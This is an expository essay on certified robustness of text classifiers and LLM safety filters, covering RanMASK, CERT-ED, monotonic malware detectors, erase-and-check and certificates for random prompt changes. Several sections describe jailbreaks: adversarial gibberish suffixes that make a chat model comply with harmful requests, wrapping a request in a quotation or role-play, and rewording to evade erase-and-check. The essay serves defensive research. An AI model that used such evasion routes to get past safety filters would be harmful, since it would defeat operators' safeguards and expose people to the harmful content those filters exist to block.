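For some texts, no algorithm can judge every edit correctly, however much computation it uses. A user can ask a chat model "What does this program print?" and paste in a program. Suppose program A prints 0 and stops, while program B first runs some other program P, ignores anything P prints, and then prints 0. Replacing A with B leaves the correct answer unchanged only if P eventually finishes, because otherwise B never prints anything. A label judge that was right about every such edit could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. In particular, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

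The argument rules out an exact label judge of any size for tasks that include arbitrary programs, but it doesn't affect film reviews. It applies more clearly to L(x) than to M(x), because A and B arguably differ in meaning even when they print the same thing. It also doesn't show that the judge must be as capable as the model, because no model can answer all of these questions either.

A time limit makes the question decidable, since one can run both programs and compare the results. But if the programs take inputs, there may be too many to try. Two functions that each take a pair of 64-bit numbers have about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs. A cautious judge can accept only changes already known to be safe, such as consistently renaming a variable in a program whose output doesn't depend on the name. This keeps edits that change the label out of the perturbation set, but it also leaves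 out most programs that do the same thing as the original.

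## Threat models that do not mention meaning

A security engineer can define the perturbation set by what an attacker can do, such as changing up to three words or adding text at the end. A program can check whether an edit is within these limits, so nobody has to judge meaning and premise 3 no longer applies. The set will include edits that change the meaning, and its value depends on who is harmed by the errors those edits force.

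### Certificates that count edits

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that synonym-based certificates assume the defender knows the attacker's word list. Their method, RanMASK, lets the attacker replace a limited number of words with anything, including misspellings. It is a form of randomized smoothing that blanks out a fixed share of the words in each copy, chosen at random, instead of swapping words for near neighbours. The classifier is trained on texts with such blanks. RanMASK then calculates how many copies could contain a word the attacker changed, and issues a certificate if the winning label would keep its majority even without those copies' votes.

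With 90% of the words blanked out, RanMASK labelled 91.1% of news articles correctly, and more than half of the articles had a certificate for any change of up to five words. With 40% blanked out, accuracy rose to 96.2%, but the median certificate covered only one word. RanMASK did worse on sentences from film reviews, where the median certificate covered one word at 92.4% accuracy and two words at 83.3%. With 90% of the words blanked out, accuracy on these sentences fell to 49.6%, because the blanks usually hid the few words that express the verdict.

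RanMASK's calculation takes the same shortcut as *CluCERT*. It uses β, the winning label's share of the votes among copies that contain a changed word. The safe value for β is 1, but Zeng and colleagues use the winning label's share among all copies, because the two shares nearly matched when they picked the changed words at random. Suppose each copy of "The plot is good." keeps two words, and the classifier votes "positive" only when "good" is one of them. It then votes "positive" on three of the six possible copies, a share of ½. β is ⅓ if the changed word is "The", "plot" or "is", and 1 if it is "good". The average over the four words is exactly ½, but an attacker would choose "good". RanMASK's published radii are therefore estimates too.

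RanMASK also doesn't cover insertions or deletions, which change the length of the text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers these edits by deleting words instead of blanking them out. It measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of word edits that turns one text into the other. To make each copy, it deletes each word independently with the same probability, for example 90%. If a copy has lost all the words that the attacker touched, it could have come from either the original or the edited text.

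Suppose the attacker replaces two words. Both disappear from a copy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so at most 19% of copies are affected. As in the method of Ye and colleagues, the winner's lead must cover twice that share, here 38 points. In general, with deletion probability p, a certificate for r edits requires a lead of at least

> 2 × (1 − pʳ).

Replacements are the worst case, so the same lead is enough for insertions and deletions. At p = 0.9, six edits require a lead of about 94 points and seven would require more than 100, so no text can have a radius above six. The table gives RoBERTa's results at the best of three deletion rates for each data set.

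| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius in edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, by topic | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| E-mails, spam or not | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| News, reliable or not | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| News, satirical or not | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

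The *Text-CRS* certificates also cover insertion and deletion, but only in restricted forms. Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculate that these certificates guarantee nothing for texts longer than two words if the attacker may make any edit.

CERT-ED also helped against actual attack programs. TextFooler reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy on film reviews to 8%, but CERT-ED's only to 54%. Against a program that inserts words, RanMASK kept 82% accuracy and CERT-ED 71%, although only CERT-ED certifies against insertions. Each attack had a ten-minute limit, and CERT-ED answers about three times as fast as RanMASK, so it probably faced more attempts.

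*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same group, adapts the deletion rate to each input because a single rate doesn't suit both short and long texts. This made the median certified set up to 10<sup>30</sup> times larger. For film reviews, raising CERT-ED's median radius from two edits to three enlarged the median certified set about five million times, so a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> corresponds to only four or five more edits in a text of that length.

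### One edit to a short review

Inserting one word turns "The plot is good." into "The plot is not good." If a certificate guarantees that the positive review keeps its label under any one-word edit, the classifier must also label the negative review positive. An honest customer who writes "The plot is not good." then gets the wrong label, even with no attacker involved. RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover insertions, but it does cover replacing "really" with "not" in "The plot is really good."

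A fixed deletion rate makes this worse for short texts. At 90%, all four words of "The plot is good." are deleted in 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66% of the copies. These empty copies all get the same label, so that label wins the vote for every four-word review. Its lead is at least 31 points, more than the 20 needed for a radius of one. If the classifier labels empty text "positive", both "The plot is good." and "The plot is bad." are certified positive. The same label wins for any review of up to six words. A lower rate for short texts, as in AdaptDel, can prevent this, but at any deletion rate, certifying "The plot is good." as positive with a radius of one means labeling "The plot is not good." positive too.

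Longer reviews usually repeat their verdict, so two edits will reverse fewer of them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, whereas the signs of fake news are normally spread over the whole article. Their results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell most for film reviews, by 5.2 points.

### What an attacker gains from changing the message

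From a security perspective, an attacker wants the edited text to achieve something. A spammer who turns "Buy your watches at this shop" into "Never buy your watches at this shop" has destroyed the advertisement. If the filter still blocks the message, its mistake harms an honest person who wants to send that warning, but doesn't help an attacker. Huang, Marchant and colleagues included spam and unreliable news in their tests because few people have a motive to attack a topic or sentiment classifier.

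One can therefore evaluate a set that is too broad by running the defended classifier on ordinary labelled texts and counting the additional errors, without searching the set for edits that reverse the meaning. CERT-ED made about 5 more errors than the undefended classifier on 2,378 test e-mails, and about 1,300 more on 25,000 film reviews. These errors have several causes, including the loss of information when the classifier sees only fragments, but all of them affect honest users. The count is only reliable if the test texts resemble real traffic. A spam filter that blocks every warning about a fraudulent shop could still score well on a test set with few such warnings.

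The reply fails when the attacker starts from a harmless text. Suppose a filter correctly passes "Please pay this invoice to our usual account." and has a certificate for one edit. A fraudster replaces "usual" with "new", and the certificate guarantees that the filter will pass the fraudulent message too. Here the change of meaning is the whole point of the attack. CERT-ED certifies the label "not spam" in the same way as the label "spam", so it allows this case. The argument from incentives only supports a certificate in one direction:

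> if f(x) = harmful, then f(x′) = harmful for every x′ in S(x).

When the classifier passes a text, this one-sided property doesn't constrain how it classifies edited versions of that text. If S(x) is too broad, the property can force false alarms, but it can't force the classifier to pass a harmful text.

### Malware features that can only be added

Malware detection has used one-sided properties for years. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a program by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it deletes a certain file. An attacker can easily make malware open extra files and ignore their contents. Removing a file operation is harder, because the malware may need it. For example, ransomware has to read and write most of the victim's files.

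Let each feature be 0 or 1, and let f(x) = 1 mean "malware". A monotonic classifier satisfies

> if every feature of x′ is at least as large as in x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If a monotonic model detects a piece of malware, it will also detect every version with additional features. In a security blog post explaining the method, Microsoft contrasts this with ordinary models, which attackers try to confuse by adding features of clean software to malware. Attackers have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

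Most of the work goes into choosing the features. Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories and removed features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as network addresses. They kept 8 categories, some only in part. They also had to reverse some features. For example, an attacker can strip a digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one from Microsoft, so the feature is 1 when the trusted signature is missing.

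On programs collected between 2011 and 2014, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9% false alarms. Both were tuned to about the same false-alarm rate, so the effect of the guarantee appears as missed malware. Combining the two, so that an alarm from either one counts, recovered most of the difference, detecting 73% at a 1% false-alarm rate. For 56% of the malware, no edit the threat model allows could prevent the combination from detecting it.

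*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are transformed suitably, so the monotonic approach is more general than it looks. The difficulty is finding that transformation, which the paper proposes to learn together with the classifier.

All of this assumes only that adding a feature never makes malware harmless. That is a much weaker requirement than a judge of whether two programs do the same thing, which no algorithm could decide in general. The assumption holds less well for words. A monotonic sentiment classifier that flags "bad" would have to label "The plot is not bad." negative. An attacker can also remove a suspicious word from a text more easily than a working part from a program, by misspelling the word or choosing another.

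### Erasing parts of a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies a one-sided property to requests for harmful information. An earlier attack program could find strings of apparent gibberish that made a chat model comply with such a request when added to it. Adding 20 tokens cut the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 handled safely to as little as 16%.

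Their defence, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

The proof is that if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the erased versions is P itself, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags P. The certified share therefore equals the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter detects. That share was 92% with Llama 2, a chat model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier.

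These percentages stay the same for any d, but they don't account for false alarms. A filter that flags every prompt would also reach 100%. False alarms become more likely as d grows, because each additional version of a safe prompt is another chance for the filter to flag it by mistake. When checking for up to 20 tokens added at the end, the procedure still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training included shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled safe, which probably helped.

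If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try erasing every possible combination of tokens, which means checking 60,460 versions of a 20-token prompt when up to six tokens are erased. Kumar and colleagues report that this takes an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with a hundredth of a second without erasing. When the added tokens come at the end of the prompt, checking a random 30% of the versions caught more than 90% of the attacks generated by one program, but this shortcut provides no certificate.

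The perturbation set is defined only by a number of added tokens, so nobody has to decide whether those tokens preserve the meaning of the request. The filter still has to recognise a harmful request, but that was already its task. Kumar and colleagues don't certify safe prompts because they think users are unlikely to try to get their own safe prompts rejected. That is reasonable for a user's own prompt, but less so when a chat model reads a web page or e-mail, where a third party might add a harmful sentence to make the filter block the whole text.

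### Additions that make a harmful text harmless

The one-sided property forces a false alarm whenever added words turn a harmful text into a harmless one. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is a safe question, but erasing the last word leaves "How do I build a bomb". If the filter flags the shorter version, erase-and-check must flag the full question too.

Quotations and denials have the same structure. Suppose a moderation filter flags "You are worthless." and has a one-sided certificate for words added anywhere:

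| Text with added words | What the addition does | Correct label | Label the certificate forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are worthless. xq vv | Adds gibberish | Harmful | Harmful |
| He wrote "You are worthless." and I reported him. | Turns the insult into a quotation | Harmless | Harmful |
| Nobody thinks you are worthless. | Turns the insult into a denial | Harmless | Harmful |

A better filter can't avoid the last two errors, because they follow from the certificate and the correct label of the original sentence. They also affect particular people, such as those who report abuse or comfort its victims. The 97% and 98% for safe prompts would be lower in a service where many users write such texts, so an operator has to measure false alarms on the service's own traffic.

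If the filter let quotations through, an attacker could put a harmful request in quotation marks and ask the model to continue the quotation. To block this attack but allow legitimate quotations, the filter would have to distinguish them by what the added words do, so the engineer would again need a judge of meaning.

The set is also too narrow. An attacker can reword the request or embed it in a role-play longer than d. Erasing tokens doesn't undo rewording, and Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. One-sided certificates therefore work best when the attacker has to keep the harmful part intact and honest users rarely surround it with words that make it harmless, conditions that malware comes closer to meeting than language does.

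### Certificates for random changes

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) assumes no attacker. It considers random changes to a prompt that a person would regard as unimportant, such as a different layout, invisible characters or typing errors. It certifies that the model answers correctly on all but a chosen share of these variants, for example 10%.

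It compares the model's margin, the lead of the correct answer's score over the others, with two effects of the random changes. They may lower the margin on average, and they make it vary from one variant to the next. In simplified form, one version of the certificate requires

> margin > average drop + standard deviation / √(allowed share of failures).

With a margin of 5, an average drop of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and an allowed share of 10%, the right-hand side is about 4.2, so the certificate holds. The formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average.

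Zhou and colleagues tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks where changes to a prompt's layout or text had lowered accuracy. Before correction, they could certify only 8% to 9% of prompts against layout changes, and 9% to 32% against invisible characters, typing errors and similar changes to the text. They then estimated the average shift in the model's scores and subtracted it. For Qwen, the certified share rose from 9% to 56% for layout changes and from 32% to 64% for text changes. The other two models improved less, and accuracy on unaltered prompts usually fell somewhat.

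An operator can learn from the certificate how often accidental variation will cause a wrong answer, but not whether an attacker can find a variant that causes one. If a model fails on 10% of variants, an attacker who tries them at random needs ten attempts on average to find a failure.

In return, the perturbation set no longer has to be exact. A random typing error may turn "good" into "food", and a few such errors may change the correct answer. If the errors that do so make up 1% of the variants, they can change the measured failure rate by at most one percentage point. A sampled audit is adequate for estimating that 1%, although it can't establish that a worst-case set is free of bad edits. The same approach could in principle extend to paraphrases, but the sample would have to contain them in the proportions in which real users write them. For a service already in use, the logged requests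 provide such a sample, although they reflect only what users have asked so far.
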